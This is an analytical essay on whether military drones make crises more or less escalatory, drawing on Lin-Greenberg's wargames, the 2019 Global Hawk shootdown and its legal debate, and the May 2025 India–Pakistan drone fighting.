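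Suppose a government considers 100 risky missions near a rival. If it flies each mission with probability $f$, the rival shoots down the aircraft with probability $s$, and the government then strikes back with probability $r$, the expected number of retaliatory strikes is

$$100 \times f \times s \times r.$$

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Government flies the mission ($f$) | 63.0% | 30.8% |
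| Rival shoots down the aircraft ($s$) | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Government strikes back ($r$) | 21.1% | 57.1% |
| Shootdowns per 100 missions considered | 32.3 | 3.2 |
| Retaliatory strikes per 100 missions considered | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Losing a drone is a little over a third as likely to lead to a retaliatory strike as losing a crewed aircraft, but drones are lost ten times as often. On these numbers, drone losses lead to nearly four times as many retaliatory strikes.

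This calculation is too rough to serve as a forecast, because the three probabilities come from questions about different missions, the groups were small, and it assumes that every pilot who is shot down dies. It is more useful for showing how much the result depends on whether the rival is more willing to shoot at a drone than at a jet. If the rival were equally willing to shoot at either, the drone column would end in 1.4 strikes, and drones would make the situation safer. They make it more dangerous once the rival is about a third more willing to shoot at them than at jets, and the officers in the survey were five times as willing.

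Counting strikes also treats them all as equally dangerous, which they may not be. A government avenging a dead crew might strike harder and find it more difficult to stop. If a strike after a pilot's death were more than about four times as likely to lead to a war as a strike after the loss of a drone, crewed flights would still carry the greater risk of war. The crewed missions would also lose about three crews. None of the experiments measures what happens after the first strike, so they can't show which kind of flight carries the greater risk of war.

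Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* uses seven survey experiments and historical cases to extend the argument that drones make conflict more frequent but less escalatory. In a review, Alnajar praises the experiments but objects that Lin-Greenberg never assesses whether these two effects together increase or reduce overall violence. The objection seems right, and it matters for policy because the book suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports. Alnajar also notes that the book concedes drones can narrow the range of settlements rivals could negotiate, but that the caveats to its policy advice omit this.

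### What governments did after real shootdowns

The dissertation's historical chapters allow a comparison between what players and survey respondents say they would do and what governments have done. In the Cold War, the United States usually refused to acknowledge the loss of a drone, even when the other side displayed the wreckage. It reacted more strongly when it lost crews, but mostly with protests. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force but did not strike. It was fighting in Vietnam at the time and needed its aircraft elsewhere.

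These cases support the finding that governments retaliate less readily for a lost drone than for a lost crew, but they also suggest that the wargame exaggerates how readily governments retaliate for a crew. The officers who played it had no other war to fight and faced no real return fire. If real governments strike less often after losing a crew than the officers said they would, replacing crewed aircraft with drones prevents less retaliation than the wargame implies.

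The closest thing to a natural experiment is a pair of shootdowns near the Turkish–Syrian border in 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. In November Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions, but it did not attack Turkey itself.

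Pakistan's response to Iranian flights fits the other half of the argument. Iran had rarely sent crewed aircraft into Pakistani airspace, but several of its drones crossed the border in 2017. Pakistan shot one down that June, although it had not fired on the few crewed aircraft that had strayed in before. Iran said nothing publicly about the loss, and the incident did not escalate.

Lin-Greenberg found no case in which major escalation followed an attack on a remotely operated drone. That finding depends on how one reads the Israeli raids of February 2018. The dissertation reasonably treats the larger raids as a response to the loss of Israel's F-16, but the first raid came before that loss. The experiments on retaliation test only what the drone's owner would do, so they do not cover escalation by the side that shot it down.

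In November 2025, after much more drone warfare, Lin-Greenberg still told MIT News that these confrontations were "not necessarily escalating". But the systematic case studies in the book stop in May 2022, as Alnajar points out. They therefore leave out most of Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with one-way attack drones, and the book gives Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel only a sentence.

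### Where the findings may not apply

One-way attack drones are a serious problem for Lin-Greenberg's argument that states show restraint after losing a drone because nobody has died. Their owners expect to lose them, so escalation depends on how the target responds if one gets through. His explanation gives no reason to expect restraint once a drone has hit a barracks. His experiments on retaliation involve an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, so they are better evidence about the loss of a Global Hawk than about a Shahed strike on an apartment block.

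Time may also have helped. Half an hour was enough for the drone team that wanted to destroy the missile site to discuss the idea and decide against it. An automated rule for responding to losses, like the one in the example of the two patrols, would have triggered a response before that discussion began. Vercesi reports that when Lin-Greenberg presented the work in 2026, audience members asked whether growing automation might change how states perceive risk and responsibility. The wargames don't test this, because people made every decision.

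The players also had no live opponent. Lin-Greenberg chose a one-sided game to avoid judging the outcome of each move. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the exchange of moves that turns an incident into a war. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones.

Finally, all the participants in these experiments were American, and most of the officials were middle-ranking military staff who would advise on how to respond to a shootdown but not make the decision. The United States could easily replace a Predator, which cost just over $4 million. An air force with only three drones might respond differently to losing one, as might a government that had told its public the border was secure. Lin-Greenberg suggests repeating the games with civilian officials and with players from other countries.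 Including officers from two rival states would be especially useful, because a state's willingness to shoot down a drone depends on how it expects the other side to react.

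## Iran's shooting down of a US drone in June 2019

Early on 20 June 2019, Iranian forces shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow waterway between Iran and Oman. The American military prepared air strikes in response, but President Donald Trump called them off shortly before they were due to begin. He faced much the same choice as the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargame. Both governments set out their positions in letters to the United Nations.

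The drone was a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk, which had a longer wingspan than a Boeing 737 and cost roughly $200 million. It carried sensors but no weapons. The case is still relevant to armed drones because the rules on entering another country's airspace cover both kinds, and shooting down either kind kills no crew whose deaths the owner might want to avenge. It is a weaker guide to how the defender would behave, because an armed drone poses a greater threat.

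### The weeks before

The United States had left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, restored sanctions, and recently sent an aircraft carrier and extra troops to the region. Attacks damaged four oil tankers off the United Arab Emirates on 12 May and two more in the Gulf of Oman on 13 June. American officials blamed Iran, which denied any involvement (UN News, 2019). The United States also accused Iran of trying to shoot down a Reaper drone that was watching one of the damaged ships, according to Lawfare's *Does the U.S. Currently Have a Right of Self-Defense Against Iran?* The shot missed the Reaper, which can carry missiles.

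In May, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had reportedly set a single American casualty as the threshold for a military response. Deeks and Anderson (2019), in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*, note that Iran had conspicuously avoided crossing it. A threshold based on casualties also left room to think that destroying a drone might go unpunished.

### Where was the drone?

Iran's ambassador to the UN, Majid Takht Ravanchi, gave his government's account in the *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative*. The drone took off at 00:14 Iranian time from an American base south of the Gulf and flew through the strait to the port of Chabahar with its identification equipment off. On its way back it entered Iranian airspace "despite repeated radio warnings", and air defences hit it at 04:05. He gave its position as 25°59′43″ N, 57°02′25″ E, near Kouh-e Mobarak.

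The American commander, Lieutenant General Joseph Guastella, called this account "categorically false" in a statement published with Air University's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Map* (2019), which shows the drone's route. He said the drone was about 34 km from the nearest Iranian land when the missile struck and never entered Iranian airspace. The territorial sea normally ends about 22 km from the coast, so the position he gave is about 12 km outside it, a distance a Global Hawk covers in little more than a minute.

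Each government published its own map. Ravanchi also argued that the wreckage had fallen in Iranian waters and that this showed where the missile had struck. This is weak evidence, because debris from an aircraft hit at high altitude can land far away, and the Americans said the wreckage fell in international waters.

Iranian accounts differ on when the warnings came. Ravanchi's letter implies that they came before the drone crossed the border, whereas President Hassan Rouhani said that Iran warned the Americans immediately after it crossed, according to statements collected by The Iran Primer (2019). The timing matters because a warning before the border gives an operator time to turn away.

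### The cancelled strike

The missile hit the drone at about 7:35 p.m. Washington time on Wednesday. Trump spent most of the next day with security advisers and congressional leaders. The United States planned to attack Iranian radar and missile sites with cruise missiles and crewed aircraft. According to the Associated Press (2019), the strike had been called off by around 7:30 on Thursday evening, so the Americans had about a day to decide.

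On Friday, Trump wrote on Twitter that a general had predicted the attack would kill 150 people, and that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He claimed to have stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due.

Other accounts differ on the details:

- **Whether Trump had approved the strike.** Trump told NBC that the final approval had not been given and no planes were in the air, as DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports. Mark Esper, whom Trump had just picked as defence secretary, later wrote that the president had approved the most damaging option and then cancelled it hours later. The Iran Times (2022) summarises Esper's memoir.
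- **When Trump learned the casualty estimate.** A Washington Post report excerpted by Small Wars Journal has officials briefing Trump on the figure earlier that day.
- **Who raised it at the end.** John Bolton, the national security adviser, wanted the strike. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, Bolton recalls Trump citing "someone unnamed" and objecting to "too many body bags".

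All these accounts agree that Trump gave expected Iranian deaths as his reason. If the Post is right, though, he was reconsidering a figure he already knew.

### Shooting down a drone over one's own territory

If the drone was in Iranian airspace, as Iran said, Deeks and Anderson think Iran could lawfully destroy it, at least after trying to warn the operator. They rely on what states have done because no written rule covers the question. Japan approved a plan in 2013 to shoot down foreign drones that ignored warnings, and Israel and India had both destroyed intruding drones. Some of these precedents are weak evidence of what is lawful in peacetime, since one of the drones belonged to Hamas and was over Israel during the 2014 Gaza war.

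In *The Global Hawk Incident*, Helal (2019) doubts that airspace rules are enough, because the Chicago Convention doesn't cover how a state may respond to an intruding military aircraft. Helal would apply the law on the use of force whenever the circumstances show hostile intent, and thinks the tension between Iran and the United States met that test. Iran would then have to show that the flight was an armed attack. A single unarmed drone looks more like a "frontier incident", the International Court of Justice's term for a minor clash that doesn't permit self-defence.

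Oddly, Helal's approach would give a state more freedom to act against a stray drone in calm times than against a spy drone in a crisis. He also concedes that Iran could plausibly argue the other side by citing the US Navy's legal handbook, which accepts that even an unarmed intelligence aircraft may pose enough of a threat to justify self-defence.

Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, sides with Deeks and Anderson. He still held on Just Security in 2025 that a state may destroy an intruding drone as a matter of law enforcement. He reasons that human rights law protects a crew's right to life, and a drone has no crew.

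Iran could have argued that a state may keep aircraft out without invoking self-defence, but it invoked Article 51 instead. It had made that simpler argument to the Court in *Oil Platforms*, an earlier case against the United States, where it also accepted that not every use of force is an armed attack. The lawyers Haque and Ingber compare that position with the 2019 letter in *Iran’s Shifting Views on Self-Defense and ‘Intraterritorial’ Force* (Just Security, 2019). Iran came close to the American view in the letter. Ravanchi claimed self-defence, though he called the flight a violation of Article 2(4) and never an armed attack, and he reserved the right to respond to "any hostile act violating its territory".

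Haque and Ingber consider self-defence the more dangerous justification. A claim of self-defence can extend to attacking the base the drone came from, if that is necessary and proportionate. Ingber argues that a state that shoots down a surveillance drone over its own territory is not using force against another state's territory or independence, so Article 2(4) of the UN Charter doesn't forbid it. Haque suggests that such an act may be a domestic matter, outside the "international relations" the article covers. Under either argument, Iran could destroy the drone without claiming a right to act beyond its borders.

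### Is destroying a drone an armed attack?

If the United States was right about the drone's location, Iran broke international law. With very narrow exceptions, destroying another state's military aircraft is a use of force, according to the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum*. Lawyers dispute whether the loss of one drone is grave enough to permit force in return.

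Schmitt's 2019 analysis of the planned strike, also on Just Security, finds this highly doubtful under the Court's test. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, and lawyers often treat this as the lower limit. Mining a warship endangers its crew, whereas the attack on the Global Hawk put no lives at risk.

The American threshold is lower, but Deeks and Anderson quote an American formula that refers to "deadly force" by another state's military, and the drone had no one aboard. They call whether the shootdown met the threshold "a question of first impression", meaning one without precedent, although they expected the US government to decide that it did.

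The United States did not at first claim self-defence when it wrote to the Security Council. In a letter dated 27 June 2019, the acting American ambassador, Jonathan Cohen, sent the Council a flight map and asked its members to hold Iran responsible. We shouldn't read the omission as a concession, because the United States had announced no strike that it would have had to report under Article 51.

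The table shows how location and the meaning of "armed attack" combine.

| | The Court's reading: only the gravest force | The American reading: any illegal use of force |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone in Iranian airspace** | Iran may shoot it down to control its airspace, though Helal disagrees. The United States may not strike back. | Iran may shoot it down on the same ground, or in self-defence if the flight was itself an illegal use of force. The United States may not strike back. |
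| **Drone in international airspace** | Iran may not shoot it down. The United States may protest, seek compensation or take countermeasures without force, but may not strike back. | Iran may not shoot it down. The United States may strike only if this is necessary to stop further attacks, and with no more force than that requires. |

The United States may use force in only one cell. Under the Court's reading, an American strike is unlawful wherever the drone was, so the two governments could leave their dispute over its location unsettled. Under the American reading, the location may decide whether a strike is lawful, and each government trusted its own map. The Court's stricter threshold is therefore better at containing a crisis when the facts are disputed, provided both sides follow it. Helal defends it on similar grounds, as a way to "short-circuit the logic of escalation".

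Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, takes one of the positions in between. He would allow a state to repel a small attack on the spot if the response is close in time to the attack. This would permit a ship to return fire but rule out bombing the battery the next day. Helal doesn't think Dinstein's position is existing law.

### Defence or reprisal?

The planned strike had a legal problem even in the one scenario that favoured the United States, because the missile had already destroyed the drone and there was no attack left to repel. Schmitt argues that a strike would have been self-defence only if the United States had reliable intelligence that more attacks were coming. Otherwise it would have been a reprisal, which is unlawful however justified the grievance.

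Iran had allegedly fired at a US Reaper drone a week earlier, which was some evidence of a pattern of attacks. But Iran insisted that it had only defended its airspace, and Schmitt found no public evidence that it planned further attacks, though he acknowledged that secret intelligence might have changed the conclusion. American talk of "retaliation" made the US legal case look weaker.

The strike also had to be necessary. The New York Times reported that the United States had carried out cyberattacks on Iranian intelligence agencies and missile-control computers. Schmitt notes that the case for bombing was weaker if such an operation could stop further launches.

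Trump's comparison of 150 deaths with one drone matches neither legal test of proportionality. The test for self-defence limits force to what is needed to stop an attack, which may do more or less damage than the victim has already suffered. Under the rule on conducting an attack, only civilian deaths count, and Schmitt thinks it very unlikely that American commanders would have proposed a strike expected to kill 150 civilians. Trump's mistake favoured restraint, but the strike would probably have been unlawful anyway.

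### What stopped the escalation?

It mattered that no Americans died. Trump said that a crew aboard would have made a "big, big difference", as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. But none of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams had recommended a strike, whereas the Pentagon offered Trump several options for retaliation and he came close to using one. The teams had no damaged tankers to consider, and their Predator cost about a fiftieth as much as the drone Iran shot down. According to Esper, Trump fixated on the drone's price and wanted to destroy something worth more.

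The size of the planned strike may also have helped to stop it. Esper had favoured a milder response and was dismayed that Trump chose the harshest option and then dropped retaliation altogether instead of choosing a smaller one. A strike expected to kill five people might well have gone ahead. Brett McGurk, a former American envoy, told PBS that after 150 deaths Iran would have felt obliged to respond, and it would then have been up to Trump to act again.

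A day's delay gave congressional leaders time to urge caution and Trump time to change course. Trump could also point to new sanctions, and the reported cyberattacks offered a way to respond without killing anyone. These options made it easier to cancel the strike, although some of his allies, including Liz Cheney, a senior Republican in Congress, called the decision weak.

Both sides offered each other excuses. Trump suggested on Thursday that somebody "loose and stupid" in Iran might have fired by mistake. Two days later Amirali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace forces of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, said that an American general or some operators might have been responsible for the intrusion. These excuses could be useful even if neither man believed them, because a government can forgive a mistake more easily than an act the other government ordered.

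Hajizadeh also claimed that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had entered Iranian airspace alongside the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. If this is true, Iran drew the same distinction as the American officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey, who were much more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed jet. Sparing the plane also kept Iran from crossing Pompeo's red line.

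### What an automatic response would have removed

The Iranians also seem to have had time to think. Nearly four hours passed between the drone's take-off and the missile, and Iran says it radioed warnings. Neither government has suggested that the decision to fire was automated.

Suppose American forces had instead had standing orders to destroy any battery that fired at one of their aircraft outside Iranian airspace. Software or a junior officer would have checked the drone's position against the American track, which placed it in international airspace, and fired within minutes. If the missiles had hit, they would have killed Iranian soldiers on Iranian soil for what Iran considered a lawful defence of its airspace. By Iran's account of the facts, the American strike could be an armed attack even by the Court's standard.

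Trump would have learned of the exchange after it happened. Nobody could have weighed the expected deaths against the loss of a drone, tried a cyber operation first or blamed a careless Iranian officer. The order would also have worked as intended, so a more reliable machine wouldn't have solved the problem.

An automatic reply that hit one battery would probably have killed far fewer than 150 people. It would also have been easier to justify as self-defence, because other American aircraft may still have been within the battery's range, whereas a strike a day later looks like punishment. The law on self-defence therefore gives a government some reason to act fast, but in 2019 the delay allowed Trump to reconsider. A government can reduce this tension between speed and deliberation by first ordering its aircraft out of range, which removes the immediate danger without a shot being fired.

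### The following months

The dispute continued despite the restraint of 20 June. In *Remarks by President Trump at a Flag Presentation Ceremony*, Trump (2019) said that the American warship USS *Boxer* had destroyed an Iranian drone on 18 July after it came within about 1,000 yards and ignored calls to stand down. Iran rejected the American account. The next day, Iranian forces boarded a British-flagged tanker in the strait, Allen (2019) reported for Britain in *Letter to President of the United Nations Security Council*. In September, missiles and drones hit the Saudi oil complex at Abqaiq. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Trump again considered a strike but didn't order one.

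The pattern changed on 27 December, when a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. "A redline was crossed," Esper wrote. The United States bombed the Iran-backed militia that it held responsible, and militia supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. On 2 January 2020 (Washington time), an American armed drone killed General Qasem Soleimani, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's foreign operations. Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. According to Esper, Iran then sent word through Swiss diplomats that it had finished retaliating.

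In the American *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Ambassador Kelly Craft listed the shootdown of the Global Hawk as an "armed attack", part of an escalating series that she said justified killing Soleimani. An analysis on Just Security disputed that description. In Iran's *Letter dated 29 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Ravanchi replied that Iran had shot down the drone in self-defence and had not carried out any armed attack on the United States.

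The shootdown led to no American air strike in June, but by January it had become part of the case for a killing. A drawback of leaving such legal disputes open is that each government could let the matter rest for months and then cite the same incident as a reason for using force or as proof of its own restraint. The contractor's death seems to have contributed far more to the January crisis than the lost drone did, but a government that treats small incidents as a series can cite both.

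## The drone exchange between India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. For the first time, each sent armed drones to damage targets in the other country. They launched hundreds of drones, with missile strikes before and after. The conflict is therefore useful for studying what drones do in a crisis already under way, but it offers little evidence of how a lone drone might start one.

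Both governments made claims they couldn't support, and fabricated videos spread online. The most useful early account is *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) adds interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, who still disagree about which country started it.

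### Four days of strikes

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later retracted the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the killings. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a "false flag operation" that India was using to justify military action.

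Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, using cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery and some munitions dropped by drones. Two of the targets were deeper inside Pakistani Punjab than anything India had attacked since 1971. Indian pilots apparently stayed on their own side of the border, but Pakistan shot down several of their jets. Pakistan claims six, Clary finds evidence for up to four, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. India says it also used the hotline between the two armies' directors-general of military operations to tell Pakistan that it would stop there if Pakistan did.

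The fighting continued for three more nights. The table follows Clary's reconstruction, except for the count of 300 to 400 Pakistani drones, which comes from Indian officials quoted in StratNews Global's *India Pakistan drone skirmishes signal new era in regional military rivalry*.

| When | Attacker | Weapons and targets | What the governments say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May, after 1 a.m. | India | Missiles, bombs, artillery and some drones at nine alleged militant sites | India: over 100 terrorists killed. Pakistan: 40 civilians killed. |
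| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan | Drones and, according to India, missiles at 15 places in northern and western India | India: the attack largely failed. Pakistan: it never took place. |
| Morning of 8 May | India | Harpy and Harop loitering munitions at air-defence radars and systems | India: a radar in Lahore neutralised. Pakistan: 25 drones shot down, four soldiers hurt. |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan | 300 to 400 drones at 36 places | India: little damage. Pakistan: no such attack. |
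| Night of 8–9 May | India | Armed drones at four air-defence sites | India: one radar destroyed. Pakistan: 48 more drones shot down. |
| Night of 9–10 May | India | Missiles, with decoy and radar-hunting drones, at 11 sites, mostly air bases | India released satellite images of damage at nine. Pakistan says it defended one base, Rafiqui. |
| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan | Larger attack drones and short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases | Pakistan: major damage at 15 air bases. India: limited damage at four sites. |

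Pakistan's drones included the Turkish Songar and Yiha-III, its own Shahpar-II, and many very basic ones that may have served mainly to clutter Indian radar screens. India relied on the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, which are Israeli loitering munitions that home in on radar signals. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) also lists Polish Warmates and the Indian-made Nagastra-1 among India's drones.

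Claims about how many drones were shot down are hard to believe in full. By 9 May Pakistani state media had counted 77 shot down. Ahmad (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, put the number India launched in the first two days at 78, which would mean almost none got through. But Pakistan's military had already admitted "partial damage" from a drone near Lahore. BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* reports that it still denied losing a radar there. Drone warheads are so small that satellite images often can't settle such disputes. A Yiha-III carries perhaps a tenth or less of the explosive in an Indian BrahMos cruise missile.

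Missile damage is easier to check. Commercial satellite images confirm hits on most of the Pakistani air bases that India named and show no meaningful damage to Indian ones. Clary concludes that India's defences largely defeated the Pakistani drones and probably many or all of the ballistic missiles.

The most consequential disagreement was about whether the first Pakistani drone wave happened. Until the last night, Pakistan's military spokesmen denied attacking anything beyond Indian posts along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Clary found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 and 9 May, but he treats the attacks as real. Plenty of video shows Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights. Because of the denial, the Pakistani public saw India's radar strikes as fresh aggression. India said it had answered "in the same domain, with the same intensity",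 while Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have thought hitting Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, was a disproportionate answer to drones over much smaller Indian cities.

### Why attacks on radars are dangerous

Air forces normally attack radars and missile batteries so that their aircraft can safely attack other targets. Dawn's *India’s ‘Israeli drone’ gamble* describes this as a mission traditionally reserved for full-scale war. India presented its radar strikes as a limited reprisal, and in one sense they were, since a radar post has a small crew and is plainly military. But losing a radar weakens air defences just as much whether the strike was a reprisal or preparation for an invasion. Clary makes the same point from India's side, noting that each successful strike left Pakistan slightly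 less able to threaten Indian aircraft in a bigger round of fighting.

A little arithmetic shows how this affects the defender. Suppose Pakistani commanders thought there was a probability $p$ that the drones were opening a larger raid. Let $L$ be what they would lose by waiting if the raid came, and $C$ the cost of escalating against a raid that was never coming. If hitting first would prevent the loss, it looks worthwhile when

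$$pL > (1-p)C.$$

At a probability of 10 per cent, waiting would have to do more than nine times as much harm as a needless escalation. At 25 per cent, the threshold falls to three times. Losing radars raises both $p$ and $L$, because a raid looks more likely and would do more harm. It also cuts the warning time, which is already short against a BrahMos flying at nearly three times the speed of sound.

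Defenders can protect a radar by switching it off, but then they can't use it to detect incoming drones. According to Ahmad, Pakistan held its fire at first to avoid revealing where its radars and missiles were. It set out decoy radars, waited for the drones to run low on fuel and shot them down once they had descended. The defence news site Quwa cites a purported Pakistani military source who said that some Harops were recording radar signals and sending them back to India for a much larger offensive.

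That source may have been guessing, but India did launch a larger raid two nights later. Clary thinks the earlier drone attacks may have made the raid easier by damaging equipment and making Pakistani crews reluctant to switch on their radars. If so, a Pakistani officer who saw the strikes of 8 May as preparation for a larger attack would have been right about their effect, whatever India intended. Pakistan's leaders had roughly a day and a half between the first radar strikes and the missile raid, so they did not have to decide in seconds. A shorter gap would have made the officer's suspicion harder to check.

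### India's right to strike and Pakistan's right to answer

India's foreign secretary said on 7 May that India had exercised its right to respond to the Pahalgam attack and to pre-empt and deter further ones. The Indian government called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature" and stressed that they had hit no Pakistani military targets. Pakistan called the strikes an act of war and reserved the right to respond in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

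One of two ways India could justify force on Pakistani soil was to argue that Pakistan itself was responsible for the attack. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state commits an armed attack if it sends an armed band to carry out violence as grave as an attack by regular troops, but not if it only gives a group weapons or other support. Clary notes that Pakistan's long record of backing militants led most outside governments to accept India's conclusion that Pakistan was culpable, although India had published little evidence linking Pakistan to the Resistance Front.

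The alternative, the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, holds that a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if the host government is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. The United States relied on it in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. Britain, Australia, Turkey and Israel have also used or endorsed it. Supporters argue that the right of self-defence would mean little if a group could attack from across a border and then be safe there.

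Many states reject the doctrine or have avoided taking a position. Mexico and Brazil have argued against it at the UN, and the Non-Aligned Movement, to which both India and Pakistan belong, opposes reinterpreting Article 51. Critics object that the attacking state judges whether its neighbour has done enough, and that it bombs the neighbour's people for something their government may not have done. The Court has not endorsed the doctrine. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo, it left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces that no state sent.

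India set out a narrower version at an informal Security Council meeting in 2021. It requires that the group has attacked repeatedly and that the host state is both unwilling to deal with the group and actively supporting it. India could say that Pakistan met all these conditions in 2025. Pakistan had offered to join a neutral investigation of the Pahalgam attack, which makes it look willing to deal with the group. But former Indian officials told McClafferty that they distrusted such offers because Pakistan had failed to act on the evidence India provided after the 2008 Mumbai attack. Each side could therefore use the offer to support its legal case.

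Even under the doctrine, India's strikes had to be necessary to prevent further attacks. They came fifteen days after the killings, and Pakistan had reportedly been emptying likely targets. Clary sees the strikes more as a coercive signal than as an attempt to weaken the groups directly. That makes them look more like an unlawful reprisal, although India said it had intelligence of further attacks.

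The doctrine also permits force only against the group, so it can't justify destroying a radar in Lahore. To justify that strike, India had to rely on a Pakistani drone attack the night before, which Pakistan says never happened. By then the governments disagreed mainly about facts. Pakistan's denial also weakened its own legal position, because a government can't easily claim self-defence for an attack it says it didn't make.

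The legal disagreement probably did not cause much of the escalation. According to Clary, hardly anyone doubted after Pahalgam that India would respond, and the debate was about the form and scale of the response. McClafferty concludes that both governments mostly escalated on purpose. The law probably mattered more because it let each government see itself as the defender. McClafferty's interviewees tended to regard their own country's moves as defensive and the other's as malicious, which made it harder to offer concessions and easier to dismiss them.

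### How much did the machines decide?

The Harop is the clearest example of automation in the conflict. Quwa describes it as a weapon designed to find and attack targets by itself, although an operator can also control it. India hasn't said whether operators controlled the Harops it used over Pakistan.

A loitering munition may have caused the most dangerous accident of the four days. During the fighting, rumours spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, an alleged nuclear storage site near Sargodha air base. The Indian Air Force denied it, and Clary found very little evidence for it. Then, in August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that a loitering munition searching for radars near Sargodha may have hit the hills after failing to find one. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports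 that he called the strike inadvertent. According to NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026), the weapon was probably a Harop.

If Chauhan is right, a sensible Pakistani precaution may have contributed to the accident. Pakistan was keeping radars silent and waiting out the drones. A radar-hunting munition that detects no radar signal keeps circling until its fuel runs low, then comes down somewhere. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, so Pakistan could have read the impact at a nuclear site as a deliberate breach. There is no public sign that it did. This looks like an accident that could have caused escalation but didn't, possibly because a Harop's small warhead did little damage to the hills.

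On defence, India linked Cold War-era anti-aircraft guns to modern radar and communication networks, according to officials quoted by StratNews Global. Its army describes the control network, Akashteer, as automated. This means that software collected and shared the tracks, but it doesn't establish whether a person or software decided to fire. The number of drones didn't obviously require automatic fire. 300 to 400 drones at 36 places average about ten per place over a whole night, although crews have much less time when drones arrive together. I know of no report that software on either side ordered a retaliatory strike, and the waves came hours apart.

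### A lower step, or a bridge to the next one?

Drones arguably limited the conflict. After 7 May, India had reason to fear for its pilots, and neither air force seems to have flown a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace on any of the four days. Drones allowed each government to respond without risking a captured pilot or a televised funeral. They also did little damage. Fewer than 200 people died in the whole conflict, more than 50 of them near the Line of Control, where the armies were firing artillery and mortars. If neither government had owned drones, Pakistan might have answered the first strikes with ballistic missiles on the first night.

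The conflict also fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that governments rarely retaliate for losing a drone. Both sides lost dozens of drones and neither seems to have treated those losses as a grievance, but both were angry about where the other side's drones were going.

The opposing case begins with Clary's observation that the fighting could have ended on 7 May. India had punished the groups it blamed and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, so each could claim a victory. But Pakistan decided that this was not enough to restore deterrence, and drones gave it a cheap and deniable way to continue. Drones also spread the fighting from sites mostly in or near Kashmir to Karachi and, on the Indian side, to a front of about 1,700 kilometres. India then used them to attack a new category of target, Pakistan's air defences.

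India's explanation of the last night supports this second reading. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, its director-general of air operations, said that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, leaders had decided to strike "where it would hurt". If he is right, two nights of drones that did almost no damage helped to bring on missile strikes against air bases. He was speaking after the fact and had reason to blame Pakistan, but the order of events fits his account, and there is no comparable evidence that the drones persuaded anyone to stop. Drones probably made each exchange less deadly but prolonged the conflict.

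The last night was the most confusing. Indian air defences apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile shortly after midnight. About two hours later, India hit Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, just over a mile from the headquarters that plans for Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later told Reuters that this attack "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to BusinessWorld. Each government believed, or at least said, that it was responding to the other. Clary doubts that either could have been sure "whose turn it was". Pakistan's military then announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons, but a few hours later the defence minister denied that anyone had scheduled one.

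### Hotlines and mediators

The military hotline worked, but slowly. At 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart and got no answer. Officially the Indian general was in a meeting, but Clary thinks the government was more likely working out what he should say. The two men first spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed at 3:30 p.m. to cease fire from 5 p.m. McClafferty's interviewees stressed that the officers at either end can't stop a war until their political leaders want to. A hotline that takes hours to produce a ceasefire can help end an exchange that lasts days, but is too slow for one that lasts minutes.

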